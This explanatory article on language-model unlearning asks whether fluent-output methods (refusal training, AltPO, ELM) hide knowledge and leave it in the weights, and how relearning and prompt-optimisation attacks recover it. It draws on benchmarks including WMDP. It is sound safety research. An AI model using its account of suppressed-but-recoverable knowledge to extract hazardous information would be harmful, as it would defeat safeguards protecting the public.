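# Does fluent output after unlearning mean that a language model's knowledge is hidden and not removed?

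## Hidden knowledge, removed knowledge and fluent output

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge and keeps the rest. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots, may want this because a person has asked them to delete personal data, because a publisher objects to a model that recites its books, or because they don't want their model to help anyone build a weapon. Training a new model without the offending text costs about as much as training the first one did, so researchers usually train the existing model a little further, on an objective designed to undo part of what it learned. Some of these objectives leave a model that writes sensible prose about the forgotten subject, and others leave one that writes gibberish. One suspicion is that the first kind of training only hides the knowledge that the second kind destroys.

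Suppose we ask three unlearned models, "Who is Harry Potter?" The first responds politely that it has never heard of him. The second describes him as a British actor, writer and director. The third repeats a single word. All three pass a test that checks only whether the answer mentions the boy wizard.

Published work has an example of each. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) includes replies in which a chatbot denies knowing about Hagrid and his magical creatures. The denial came from a guardrail placed around the model. The weights (the numbers set in training, which store a model's knowledge) were unchanged, so whatever the model knew about Hagrid was still there. The reply about a British actor comes from *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), for which Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich did retrain the weights. *TOFU*, by Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), shows a model that began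 a plausible sentence about a novelist's next project and then repeated "running running running".

None of these outputs shows whether the knowledge is still in the weights. A model might say it doesn't know the books because it was never trained on them, or because it was trained to say so. A wrong answer can be a guess or a substitute the model was trained to give. Gibberish may mean that the knowledge is gone, or only that the model can no longer express it. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) lists confusing a model with its outputs among the basic mistakes in this area.

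### What counts as removal

An unlearning method usually works from two collections of text: a forget set, which holds the data whose knowledge should be removed, and a retain set, which holds data whose knowledge should stay. The forget set is normally a sample from a larger forget domain, which includes questions that are not in the set. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha and Allouah, 2026) examines requests to stop a model reciting particular songs and books. Obvious ways of picking the passages, such as searching for exact matches, often gave weak results. Passages chosen with knowledge of the test stopped the recitation almost completely, but unlearning them damaged material outside the requests. So a model can retain knowledge because its forget set was poorly chosen, whatever the training objective.

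The standard for real ignorance is a retain model, which is trained from the start without the forget set. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues, 2026) points out that hardly anyone can afford to make one for knowledge that a large model picked up in its original training. TOFU avoids this expense by using invented facts. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 make up 200 authors, with 20 questions and answers about each, and fine-tuned (further trained) existing models on them. The forget set is 2, 10 or 20 of these authors, and a retain model can be made cheaply by fine-tuning the same starting model on only the others.

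To compare an unlearned model with the retain model, Maini and colleagues compute a "truth ratio" for every forget-set question. This is the average probability the model gives to several wrong answers, divided by the probability it gives to a paraphrase of the right one, with both adjusted for length. They then use a statistical test to check whether the ratios from the two models could come from the same distribution. They tried four unlearning methods, and the test distinguished every resulting model from the retain model, even when there were only two authors to forget.

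A retain model lacks the removed knowledge, but its answers can still overlap with the right ones. Before any training on the invented authors, Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 on a measure of word overlap with the right answers that runs from 0 to 1. After training, it scored 0.98. Presumably, a decent guess at a novelist's biography gets some of the words right by repeating the question and using stock phrases. Retraining a model without certain data also does not guarantee that its output will not resemble that data. Bogen and colleagues give the example of an image model retrained without any copyrighted picture of Spiderman, which might still draw something very like him from what it learned elsewhere.

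Unlearning can therefore go too far. *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead* (2026) measures this with a privacy score, based on how well an outsider can tell that a text was in the training data. The score is close to −100 before unlearning, 0 for the retain model and positive for a model that has overshot it. One widely used method, NPO, went from −100 to +52, because its objective keeps rewarding lower probabilities for the forgotten text even after the model matches the retain model. Gibberish is a clear case of overshooting, since a healthy model that had never been trained on text about an author would not answer "running running running".

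Let C(M) be the smallest number of examples or training steps needed to bring model M up to a fixed score on the forget domain. Removal means that the unlearned model's weights make the knowledge no easier to recover than to teach to a retain model, so C(unlearned) must be at least as large as C(retain). Suppression means that the weights still hold the knowledge but the model has stopped showing it, and C(unlearned) is far smaller than C(retain). Many real models will fall somewhere between.

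Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a stricter definition of removal. It applies to facts that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If unlearning removed such a fact, the final weights should not differ in any predictable way between a world where the correct year is 1948 and one where it is 1949. Formally, I(U(θ), Y) = 0, where Y is the answer, θ the trained weights, U the unlearning process and I the mutual information, which is zero when knowing one quantity does not help predict the other. They estimate the remaining information by fine-tuning the model on some of the unlearned facts and testing it on others.

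These definitions need the comparison with a retain model because knowledge that returns after a hundred steps of fine-tuning may have been hidden, or may have been learned afresh in those steps. Deeb and Roger identify the lack of this baseline as the main weakness of relearning tests. *UNO* (2025), a study of image generators, includes the baseline by giving the same 50 updates to unlearned models and to a retrained one. The unlearned models regained less of the forgotten class than the retrained model did on handwritten digits, but all of them regained more on celebrity faces. Recovery tests can also give false positives. *SoK*, a survey by Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), describes attacks that optimise a model's input so freely that they extract "forgotten" facts from models that never saw them.

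C(M) is the effort required by the easiest route to recovering the knowledge, but a test measures only the routes that somebody tried. Easy recovery therefore proves that the knowledge was suppressed, but a failed attempt doesn't prove that it was removed, especially as some unlearning methods slow down fine-tuning and leave the knowledge intact.

Papers use "suppression" and "removal" differently. Ren and colleagues classify methods by what they are intended to do. They count training on refusals and on wrong answers as suppression, and gradient ascent (training that lowers the probability of the forgotten text) as removal, but then argue that in practice gradient ascent also only suppresses. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) calls gradient ascent and NPO "suppression" for a different reason, which is that they overshoot the retrained model. Under Ren and colleagues' usage,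 refusal training is suppression by definition, so no experiment could show that it removes knowledge. Defining both terms by how hard the knowledge is to recover keeps that question open.

### The other test beds

TOFU tests knowledge that a model acquired in a short round of fine-tuning. The other two common tests cover knowledge from the original training, so producing a retain model for them would require repeating that training on filtered text.

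*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of four-choice questions on hazardous biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Li and colleagues ran their unlearning experiments on biology and cybersecurity. The questions cover knowledge close to the truly dangerous material, but not that material itself, so that publishing them reveals little dangerous information. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, scored 65.5% on the biology questions before unlearning and 29.3% after the paper's proposed unlearning method, compared with 25% for guessing.

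The scoring uses only which of the letters A to D the model gives the highest probability, so a model that can only produce gibberish and a model that writes fluent paragraphs may both score 25%. Li and colleagues also ran a small trial with an automated search for attack prompts, using one question from each of the two subjects. The unlearned model was still printing gibberish after 2,500 steps, which they took as a sign of resilience. Two questions are a small sample, and a model that had kept its knowledge but lost the ability to express it might also have printed gibberish.

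Eldan and Russinovich tried to make Llama-2-7B-Chat forget the Harry Potter books by fine-tuning it on text in which generic words replaced the names and objects of the series. They measured the result with a "Familiarity" score, for which GPT-4 grades how much a model's continuations draw on the books. Familiarity fell by 77%. But when Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) gave the same fluent model trivia questions in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, it did better than the original model on the short-answer ones. They suspect that Familiarity overstates the method's success, because a high score requires the vocabulary that the training taught the model to avoid.

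### Measuring fluency

Fluent output here means grammatical, coherent text in reply to prompts about the subject the model was meant to forget, whether that text is a refusal, an evasion or a wrong answer. Degenerate output means repetition, random tokens (word fragments) or no text.

Reverse perplexity measures how fluent a model's output is. In *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024) prompt an unlearned model with WMDP questions, let it write up to 500 tokens, and pass the text to a different model, Llama-3.1-8B. For a text of N tokens, the perplexity is exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability that the second model assigns to token i given the tokens before it. The perplexity would be 1 if every token had a probability of 1, and it is very high for random strings.

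The other common measure is MT-Bench, a set of general conversations in which another language model grades the replies. These conversations hardly touch the forget domain, so a model can score well on MT-Bench and still be much less fluent in that domain. RMU, a method that scrambles a model's internal activity on hazardous text, only lowered Zephyr-7B's MT-Bench score from 7.3 to 7.2, but it raised the model's reverse perplexity on WMDP prompts from 6.0 to 24.8.

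Reverse perplexity can also be low because text is repetitive, so a low score has to be checked against the text itself. Once a phrase has been repeated often enough, the next repetition is easy to predict, and each further token lowers the average. When Gandikota and colleagues replaced two parts of their method with random targets, the resulting model scored 9.5, compared with 11.0 for the full method. Yet the one sample they print from that model is a nonsense word with a running count, though other samples may have read better. On Llama-3-8B, RMU scored 4.1 and the original model 9.1, but it is very unlikely that RMU improved the prose.

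### Three readings of the claim

The claim "fluent unlearning hides knowledge" can be about correlation, cause or diagnosis, and evidence for one of these may not be evidence for the others.

Read as a correlation, the claim is that unlearning methods which keep text fluent are easier to reverse. To test it, one would apply many methods to the same model and forget set, tune them to the same drop in ordinary accuracy, and put the same effort into recovering the knowledge from each. The claim holds if knowledge comes back more easily from the fluent models, and fails otherwise. The methods must be matched in strength because more aggressive training may both damage fluency and erase more knowledge. Fluent methods also differ from one another. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, copy hidden states (the model's intermediate numbers) from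 an unlearned model into the original, and check whether the original can still read the answer from them. Their score runs from 0 (knowledge intact) to 1 (as little left as in the retain model). A method that trains plausible alternative answers scored 0.82 and one that trains "I don't know" scored 0.25, while a gradient-ascent method with no fluent target for the forget set scored 0.52.

On the narrower, causal reading, the part of the objective that rewards fluent text makes the method hide knowledge. Testing this requires removing only that fluency term and comparing how hard the knowledge is to recover, at equal accuracy, with and without it. If recovery is harder without the term, the term causes the hiding. If the difficulty doesn't change, any correlation must come from something else, perhaps from how far each method moves the weights. Gandikota and colleagues removed the term and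 found that reverse perplexity on Zephyr-7B rose from 11.0 to 29.8, while accuracy on the biology questions fell only slightly, from 29.7% to 27.6%. They did not report how easily the knowledge could be recovered from each version, so their results don't settle whether the term causes the hiding.

Read as a diagnosis, the claim is that someone who sees only a model's text can use its fluency to judge whether knowledge is hidden or removed. Fluent text is evidence of suppression only if models with suppressed knowledge write fluently more often than models that have lost it. The claim would be supported if recovery tests on a large collection of unlearned models showed that suppression was clearly more common among the fluent ones. Fluent models that have lost the knowledge count against it, as do babbling models whose knowledge can be recovered.

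The probability of suppression before seeing any output also matters, and it is probably high, because *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) found that most approximate unlearning methods only suppress knowledge. In an invented example, 90 of 100 unlearned models have suppressed their knowledge, and 60 of those write fluently. The other 10 have lost it, and 5 of those write fluently. Seeing fluent text then raises the probability of suppression from 90% to 92%. If all 10 models that lost their knowledge wrote fluently, as a retain model would, seeing fluent text would instead lower the probability to 86%.

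## Training objectives that keep answers fluent

Most unlearning methods minimise a sum of two losses, which Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) write as ℓ_f(θ) + λ·ℓ_r(θ) in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, where θ is the model's weights. The forget loss ℓ_f is low when the model has changed its behaviour on the forget set, the retain loss ℓ_r is low when it still does well on the retain set, and λ sets the weight of the retain loss. The retain losses are much alike, so the methods differ mainly in the forget loss. To keep answers fluent, the forget loss needs a target, which is the text or set of probabilities that the model should produce in place of the forgotten answer. The choice of target matters here because a model can meet some targets, but not others, by following a single simple rule such as "refuse whenever this author comes up".

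### Generic continuations

One of the earliest of these methods comes from *Who's Harry Potter?*, which first considers lowering the probability of every word in the books and gives two reasons against it. First, most words in a novel have little to do with that novel. If a character says "Hello. My name is Harry", making "Harry" less likely at that point mostly damages the model's ability to use the phrase "my name is". Second, lowering one word's probability doesn't control which word replaces it. After "Harry Potter's two best friends are", the original model put almost all its probability on "Ron" and "Hermione", so making "Ron" less likely would only make "Hermione" more likely.

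What they wanted for each word was a "generic prediction", the next word that a model never trained on the books would choose. To estimate it, they trained a copy of the model further on the books and compared the logits of the two versions. (A logit is the raw score a model gives each possible next token. Exponentiating the scores and dividing by their total turns them into probabilities.) Their formula is

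v_generic = v_baseline − α·ReLU(v_reinforced − v_baseline),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and α was 5. A token whose score rises after more training on the books presumably has something to do with them, so it loses five times the rise. If the score of "Ron" went from 10 to 11, for example, its generic score would be 5.

This did not work where the original model already predicted the next word with near certainty, because the extra training then changed very little. So Eldan and Russinovich also had GPT-4 list about 1,500 names and expressions specific to the series, with a generic substitute for each. Hogwarts became "Mystic Academy" and Quidditch became "Skyball". They swapped these substitutes into the passages, ran the original model on the result, and corrected its predictions with the formula above. Finally, they fine-tuned the model to make the corrected predictions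 when given the unaltered passages, so that it learned to continue a passage about Harry and Ron as if it were about Jon and Tom.

Eldan and Russinovich aimed to break the link between "Harry Potter" and "magic", and about 150 training steps were enough to change the model's completions. The probability of "magic" after "Harry Potter studies" fell from 22% to zero within 120 steps, while that of "the" rose from 9% to 57%. They found only a few leaks, such as the model still naming Hogwarts when asked for famous fictional schools. But they warned that someone examining the token probabilities might find familiarity that the completions don't show. That seems right, since the training only changes how the model continues passages of this kind and includes no step that would stop it from recognising a correct answer.

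### Saying "I don't know"

A simpler target is a refusal. Maini and colleagues wrote a list of them for TOFU, including "That's outside my area of expertise" and "I'm drawing a blank on that one". The plain version of this method fine-tunes the model in the ordinary way on forget-set questions, with refusals as the answers. *OpenUnlearning* (2025), a software framework for comparing unlearning methods, calls it IdkNLL. For a question x and a refusal a, the forget loss is −log π_θ(a|x), where π_θ(a|x) is the probability the model gives to the refusal. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) used the same loss as a baseline, with an added retain term.

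The right answer doesn't appear in this loss. Its probability has to fall as the refusal's rises, because the probabilities of all possible responses sum to one, but this effect occurs almost entirely at the first few words. Once an answer has begun "She was born in", the loss does not directly lower the probability of the right town, because none of the refusals in the training data begin that way. This may help explain why the method scored so low on Lee and colleagues' depth measure.

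IdkDPO adds that pressure. It uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that developers normally use to train chatbots on pairs of better and worse replies. Here the refusal is the better reply and the forgotten answer is the worse one. Mekala, Dorna and colleagues (2024), in *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*, write the loss for a question x, an alternative reply a and the forgotten answer y as

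ℓ_DPO(a, y | x) = −(2/β)·log σ( β·log[π_θ(a|x)/π₀(a|x)] − β·log[π_θ(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] ).

In this formula π₀ is the model before unlearning, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and β controls how soon the loss levels off. The full IdkDPO objective is

ℓ_IdkDPO = ℓ_DPO(refusal, y | x) + w·(−log π_θ(y_r|x_r)),

where x_r and y_r are a question and answer from the retain set and w is a weight.

The DPO part of the loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. It falls by the same amount whether training makes the refusal 100 times as probable or the forgotten answer one-hundredth as probable, without changing the other. Training usually does some of both, but the loss doesn't determine how much of each.

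A fluent target doesn't guarantee fluent output either. Mekala and colleagues had GPT-4o mini score answers to forget-set questions from 0 to 1 on whether they were sensible and consistent with the question. After training to forget a tenth of the TOFU authors, an IdkDPO model scored 0.65, while the retain model scored 1.0. Some of the IdkDPO model's answers were nonsense, and others contradicted the question, for example by changing the author's name. Mekala and colleagues attribute this to the fixed refusals, which are so different from the answers the model would otherwise give that learning them requires drastic changes to the weights.

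The plain refusal loss may damage a model's general abilities more than the preference loss does. Fan and colleagues compared DPO with IDK+AP, which trains on refusals directly and adds a term to protect normal answers on the retain set, and found that IDK+AP did more damage. They suspected that it pushes the model too strongly towards one exact wording, whereas DPO only requires the refusal to become more likely relative to the forgotten answer. When they ran DPO briefly before switching to IDK+AP, the model kept more of its abilities. This fits their explanation, but they tested it on only this pair of methods.

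### Plausible alternative answers

AltPO, the method that Mekala and colleagues proposed, keeps the preference loss and changes the target. They prompt the original model with each forget-set question and its answer, and have it write a new answer with different facts. If the truth is that an author writes historical fiction, the alternative might be that she writes thrillers. The objective is

ℓ_AltPO = E_a[ℓ_DPO(a, y | x)] + w·(−log π_θ(y_r|x_r)),

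where E_a is an average over several alternatives for the same question. With only one alternative, the model would learn to repeat a single falsehood with confidence. Training on several leaves it uncertain, which is closer to how a model that had never seen the author would behave.

In the same TOFU test, AltPO scored 0.86 for sensible answers, compared with 0.65 for IdkDPO and 0.20 for NPO, which has no target answers for forget-set questions. Mekala and colleagues also ran the answers through a gibberish detector and compared the scores with those of the retain model. The AltPO model's scores did not differ significantly from the retain model's (p = 0.92), but the other two models' scores clearly did. All three models passed the truth-ratio test, which every method in the original TOFU study had failed. That test uses the probabilities of prepared sentences, so a model can pass it even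 if its own answers are nonsense.

The alternative answers come from a model that knows the right answer and has it in the prompt, so they may keep part of the truth. Training on a false answer that changes the city but keeps the country, for example, would still teach the correct country. Mekala and colleagues acknowledge that a model never trained on the forget set would be a safer source, since it couldn't leak anything.

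### Lowering one word at a time

*UNDIAL* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to forget a text without using refusals or invented facts. At each position in the text, the method takes the original model's logits, subtracts a fixed amount γ from the logit of the token that actually comes next, and converts the result into probabilities. The model then learns to match these probabilities. This is a form of self-distillation, because the model learns from an edited version of its own predictions.

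Subtracting γ divides the odds of the forgotten token by e^γ and keeps the probabilities of the other tokens in the same proportions to one another. If the model gives the forgotten token a probability of 0.9, the target probability is about 0.31 when γ is 3 and about 0.0004 when γ is 10. The target stays fixed throughout training, so training can stop when the model reaches it. Dong and colleagues argue that gradient ascent and NPO have no such end point and so continue until the model collapses.

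The test of UNDIAL used passages that GPT-Neo, a small model with 125 million parameters, had memorised from its training data. With γ at 3, a measure of how much memorised text the model reproduces fell from 0.202 to 0.111, while its score on MAUVE, which compares generated text with human writing, only dropped from 0.718 to 0.674. Gradient ascent reduced memorisation to a similar level, 0.092, but MAUVE fell to 0.119. A lightly trained NPO model did about as well as UNDIAL, with scores of 0.114 and 0.685, but deteriorated with further training. With γ at 30, UNDIAL cut memorisation to 0.013 and still scored 0.437 on MAUVE. For the MAUVE comparison, the models continued general text from WikiText, so the scores don't show how they write about the forgotten material.

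UNDIAL is also open to Eldan and Russinovich's objection to lowering the probability of single words. Its training target promotes the original model's second choice of word, and after "Harry Potter's two best friends are" that may be "Hermione". This matters more when the aim is to remove what a model knows than when it is to stop the model reciting a passage word for word.

### Rewritten safe answers

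In *ReLearn* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), the replacement is a vague but relevant answer. When asked for an invented person's email address, the retrained model responds that fans can reach her through conventional electronic channels. A separate language model writes the replacement answers, and another pass checks that they contain nothing sensitive. If an answer fails, the system writes a new one.

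Xu and colleagues also reword each question, place it in a new context, add noise to it and change its logic, for instance by asking for the parts of an email address instead of the whole address. They turn some answers into sentence-completion exercises so that the model learns to be vague there too, not only in reply to questions. The loss has three parts: cross-entropy (the usual training loss, the negative log-probability of the target text) on the rewritten answers and some general conversation, cross-entropy on the retain set, and a penalty for drifting from the original model's probabilities on the retain set. Like IdkNLL, this loss has no term that directly lowers the probability of the old answer.

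On KnowUnDo, a test built around sensitive personal information, ReLearn made Llama-2-7B-chat forget 85% of the target answers and keep 74% of the others. GPT-4o rated the fluency of its replies to forget-set questions at 4.94 out of 5, about the same as before unlearning. The NPO version with the best retention forgot 98% of the target answers but kept only 40% of the others, and it scored 1.12 for fluency. The test counts an answer as forgotten if it mentions few of the key names and details or contradicts the right answer. A model that still stored an address but had learned to be vague about it would therefore get a full forgetting score. So would a model that printed "at at at", as one trained with gradient ascent did.

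In *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) train models to reason about whether a question falls within the forget domain and then to refuse with an explanation. They say that new response patterns alone are not enough to remove the old knowledge, so they add a loss based on gradient ascent. Removing this loss lowered a score for the quality of the model's replies to WMDP biology questions from about 7.0 to 5.5 out of 10. Removing the fluent target instead lowered both this score and the score for general abilities to zero. But a language model assigns the reply score based on relevance, refusal and helpfulness, so this experiment doesn't show whether the gradient-ascent loss removed anything from the weights.

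### Erasure of Language Memory

Gandikota and colleagues proposed Erasure of Language Memory (ELM) for unlearning broad subjects such as hazardous biology. ELM derives its training target by comparing the same model's predictions under two prompts. One prompt puts a phrase such as "written by an expert in bioweapons" before a text, which shifts the model's next-token predictions toward what an expert would write. The other uses "written by a novice" instead. A token that is much more likely under the expert prompt probably reflects specialist knowledge.

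The justification is Bayes' rule. A model that can say how probable a text is, given that an expert wrote it, can also be used in reverse to estimate how probable it is that an expert wrote a given text. The relative odds of novice and expert authorship are proportional to P(text|novice)/P(text|expert). ELM multiplies the original probabilities by this ratio, raised to a power η that sets the strength of the change:

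P_erased(x) ∝ P(x)·(P(x|novice)/P(x|expert))^η.

Here x is the next token, and all the probabilities depend on the text so far. The symbol ∝ means the results still have to be divided by their sum. Suppose there are only three possible tokens and η is 1.

| Token | Original | Expert | Novice | Novice ÷ expert | Original × ratio | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
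| B | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 3.33 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 6.00 | 0.60 | 0.34 |

The products add up to 1.75, and dividing each one by that sum gives the target. Token A, the expert's most likely token, falls from 60% to 9%. In practice, Gandikota and colleagues set η to 500. With that value, the formula puts almost all the probability on C, the token with the highest ratio, although the original model gave it only 10%.

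The training loss has three terms, each with its own weight:

ℓ_total = λ₁·ℓ_erase + λ₂·ℓ_retain + λ₃·ℓ_fluency.

The erase loss is the cross-entropy between the new model's predictions and P_erased on forget-set text. The retain loss is the cross-entropy between the new model's predictions and the original model's on retain-set text. Both losses train the model to continue text written by others, but a model answering a question has to continue text it generated itself. The fluency loss trains it to do this. The system takes a forget-set prompt, adds a sentence saying that the subject is harmful and proposing a more pleasant subject, and generates a continuation from P_erased. The new model then trains on that continuation, token by token.

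ELM trains low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, rather than retraining the whole model. It attaches them only to some early layers (layers 4 to 7 in Zephyr-7B). Gandikota and colleagues chose these layers because earlier research had located factual knowledge in the early and middle layers, and because adapters on later layers erased less in their own trials.

They then removed each loss in turn on Zephyr-7B. In the results below, "biology" means accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

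| Zephyr-7B | Biology | MMLU | Reverse perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.4% | 58.5% | 6.0 |
| Full ELM | 29.7% | 56.6% | 11.0 |
| No fluency loss | 27.6% | 55.7% | 29.8 |
| No erase loss | 64.8% | 58.0% | 2.7 |
| No retain loss | 24.3% | 23.6% | 22.0 |

The extreme target may partly explain why the model wrote gibberish without the fluency loss, since always choosing the token with the highest novice-to-expert ratio is a poor way to write a sentence.

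In the row without the erase loss, the model still had the fluency loss, which trained it on text that moves away from the subject, and its accuracy did not fall. Training on fluent, evasive text therefore left the knowledge fully available to a multiple-choice test. In the complete method, the erase loss is what lowers accuracy, and on Zephyr-7B adding the fluency loss raises it by only two points.

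The fluency loss restored more accuracy on Llama-3-8B. Without it, biology accuracy was 28% and reverse perplexity was 22.3. Accuracy rose to 34%, 37% and 39% at fluency weights of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, then fell to 35% at 2.0. Gandikota and colleagues conclude that too much weight on fluency interferes with erasure. Each result comes from a single training run, but accuracy was at least six points higher with the fluency loss than without it. This is some evidence for the causal reading of the claim, though it concerns ordinary accuracy and not recovery.

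Larger models did not need the fluency loss. Qwen2.5-32B scored 32.7% on biology with a reverse perplexity of 5.1 without the loss, compared with 33.1% and 4.8 with it. Llama-3-70B did slightly better on both measures without the loss, at 32.1% and 4.3 compared with 33.7% and 4.8. Gandikota and colleagues suggest that large models are better at telling expert text from novice text, which makes the erase target precise enough not to disturb the rest of the sentence. The versions trained without the loss stayed fluent, so if their knowledge is hidden and not removed, the loss can't be the cause.

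Output can count as fluent here without being coherent. When asked one question about a viral protein, ELM's Zephyr model wrote about computer viruses and then the release date of a video game. The sentences are grammatical, but the reply is clearly not a real attempt to answer the question. Gandikota and colleagues list poor coherence among the method's limitations.

Other researchers' versions of ELM have erased less. Fan and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with several methods for 125 steps each, then had the models answer WMDP questions in their own words after two examples of the answer format. A separate language model checked whether each reply implied the right answer. The original model's replies did so 70% of the time, compared with 38% for ELM, 24% for DPO with refusals and 7% for IDK+AP. Fan and colleagues used a different training set-up from Gandikota and colleagues,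 so their version of ELM may be a weak one. Still, all three methods aim at fluent replies, and ELM's replies implied the right answer about five times as often as IDK+AP's.

### The Harry Potter comparison

Gandikota and colleagues also used ELM to make Llama-2-7B-Chat forget Harry Potter, and compared the result with the model that Eldan and Russinovich had released. They tested the models with four-choice questions about the series, adapted from two-choice questions by Lynch and colleagues. The RMU method scrambles a model's internal activity.

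| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Harry Potter questions | MMLU | Reverse perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 66.4% | 47.0% | 3.6 |
| Who's Harry Potter | 58.6% | 43.1% | 3.4 |
| RMU | 51.0% | 44.2% | 3.7 |
| ELM | 38.3% | 45.3% | 3.4 |

The Who's Harry Potter model writes as fluently as the original, and its multiple-choice accuracy is less than eight points lower. Guessing would give 25%, so it has kept about four fifths of the original's advantage over chance. The model learned to produce the generic continuations it was trained on, and it describes Harry Potter as a British actor, but it can still pick the right answer from a list.

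ELM has the same reverse perplexity but keeps about a third of the advantage. So two methods can produce equally fluent text and differ widely in how much knowledge a simple test detects. The comparison isn't entirely even, because Gandikota and colleagues tuned their own method for this task and used the older model as it was. They also say RMU might do better with more tuning. But even without the comparison, 58.6% is a high score for the older model, which is supposed to have forgotten the books.

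### Why output losses might favour hiding

All of these forget losses depend only on the probabilities that the model assigns to text, and many different internal states produce the same probabilities. One model might refuse because it has no information about an author, while another might compute the right answer and then replace it with a refusal just before the output. If both models give the refusal a probability of 99%, IdkNLL gives them the same loss.

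Training also starts from a model that knows the answer, so a change that covers up the answer may be easier to reach than one that removes it. Imagine a model whose final layer gives the right answer a logit of 5 and "I don't know" a logit of 0, with no other options. The right answer then has a probability of 99.3%. If some internal signal switches on whenever a question concerns the forget domain, training can use that signal to add 10 to the logit of "I don't know". The refusal now has a probability of 99.3%, and the loss is so close to zero that further training changes little else. The right answer still has a logit of 5, so if something turns the signal off, its probability returns to 99.3%.

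Real models may do something like this. Lee and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hong and others that found that unlearning by fine-tuning mainly changed how strongly the final layers drew on stored knowledge and left the knowledge itself intact.

This is a good argument that a model can satisfy a fluent loss by hiding knowledge, but it doesn't establish that fluent methods hide more than others. Gradient ascent and NPO, which often produce gibberish, also depend only on output probabilities. NPO's forget loss is the DPO formula above without the alternative reply. The imaginary model could satisfy either loss by subtracting 10 from the logit of the right answer whenever the signal is on, and the knowledge would be just as easy to bring back. If output losses don't determine what happens inside the model, that is true whether or not the output makes sense.

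A better version of the argument would depend on when training stops changing the weights. Training toward a refusal or an adjusted set of probabilities has a target, and the gradients shrink as the model approaches it. Gradient ascent has no target, so it keeps changing the weights after the answer has disappeared from the output. These further changes may reach layers that a refusal loss would leave alone, and they may also damage much that is unrelated to the forget set. In that case, the gibberish would be a side effect of the larger changes, and a method that changed the weights as much but kept output fluent might erase as much.

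Fluent targets also differ in how easily a model can learn to produce them through a change close to its output. The same refusal works for every question in the forget set, so one signal and one adjustment are enough. AltPO needs a different set of false answers for each question, and the 20 forgotten authors have 400 questions between them. The model could in principle learn all of these answers on top of the true ones, but no single adjustment would produce them. This fits the results of Lee and colleagues, where AltPO erased knowledge much more deeply than IdkNLL. Refusals could be easier to produce with a late change even if, as Mekala and colleagues hold, they need more drastic changes to the weights than plausible alternatives do, because a large change can still be close to the output.

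ELM can't work through a late change, because its adapters are in the early layers and the later layers' weights stay the same. Gandikota and colleagues also trained probes, which are small classifiers, on the hidden states and found little of the knowledge in any layer. But an early change could still hide the knowledge. If the adapters make a question about viruses look like a question about something else, the later layers never retrieve the relevant facts, even though any facts stored in their weights are still there.

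## Training objectives that produce degenerate text

Gradient ascent is the simplest unlearning objective, and it has no target. Ordinary training lowers −log π_θ(y|x), the loss on an answer y to a question x. Gradient ascent raises this loss on the forget set, which is the same as minimising

ℓ_GA = log π_θ(y|x).

*Negative Preference Optimization* explains that the model learned the forget set by lowering the ordinary loss, so raising that loss should roughly undo the learning. But ℓ_GA has no minimum. It is −4.6 when the answer has a probability of 1% and −23 when the probability is one in ten billion, and it can keep falling as long as training continues.

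### What takes the answer's place

Eldan and Russinovich's objection applies here because ℓ_GA doesn't control what replaces the right answer. The probability taken from the right town could go to other towns, making the answer fluent but wrong, or it could all go to the word "running", making the answer nonsensical.

Gradient ascent may favour the second outcome because of how it redistributes probability. If training could freely adjust each token's logit for a single prediction, one step of size η would lower the correct token's logit by η(1 − p), where p is its probability, and raise every other token's logit by η times that token's own probability. The most likely alternative's logit would therefore rise the most, and its lead over the other alternatives would grow with every step. In a real model, all predictions share the same weights, so a token that gains in one sentence may also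 gain in others. This may partly explain why collapsed models repeat one word.

Gradient ascent also keeps lowering the right token's logit by about η at every step, even when p is already close to zero. *Negative Preference Optimization* derives this for a simple classifier and calls the resulting damage to language models "catastrophic collapse". On the TOFU task with two authors to forget, gradient ascent came closest to the retain model at its sixth update and then got drastically worse.

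### Gradient difference

Gradient difference adds a retain loss:

ℓ_GD = log π_θ(y|x) − λ·log π_θ(y_r|x_r),

where the second term is the same retain loss that IdkDPO uses. It rises when the model gets worse at retained answers, so training now has a reason to protect them. But the sum still has no minimum. With λ at 1, if the log-probability of a forgotten answer falls from −50 to −100, the total loss goes down even if the loss on a retained answer rises by 40. The added term also protects only what the retain set covers.

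Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, applied 12 unlearning methods to Llama-3.1-8B using the WMDP material and measured each model's perplexity on existing text before and after. This is ordinary rather than reverse perplexity, so it is high when the unlearned model gives a text a low probability. The table shows roughly how many times higher the perplexity was after unlearning. "Neighbouring text" is material from the same fields as the forget set that the model should keep.

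| Method | Forget-domain text | Neighbouring text | General text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 10^72 | 10^70 | 10^3 |
| Gradient difference | 10^72 | 10^70 | 10^2 |
| NPO | 10^31 | 10^30 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 10^31 | 10^28 | 1.0 |
| RMU | 10^4 | 10^2 | 1.0 |

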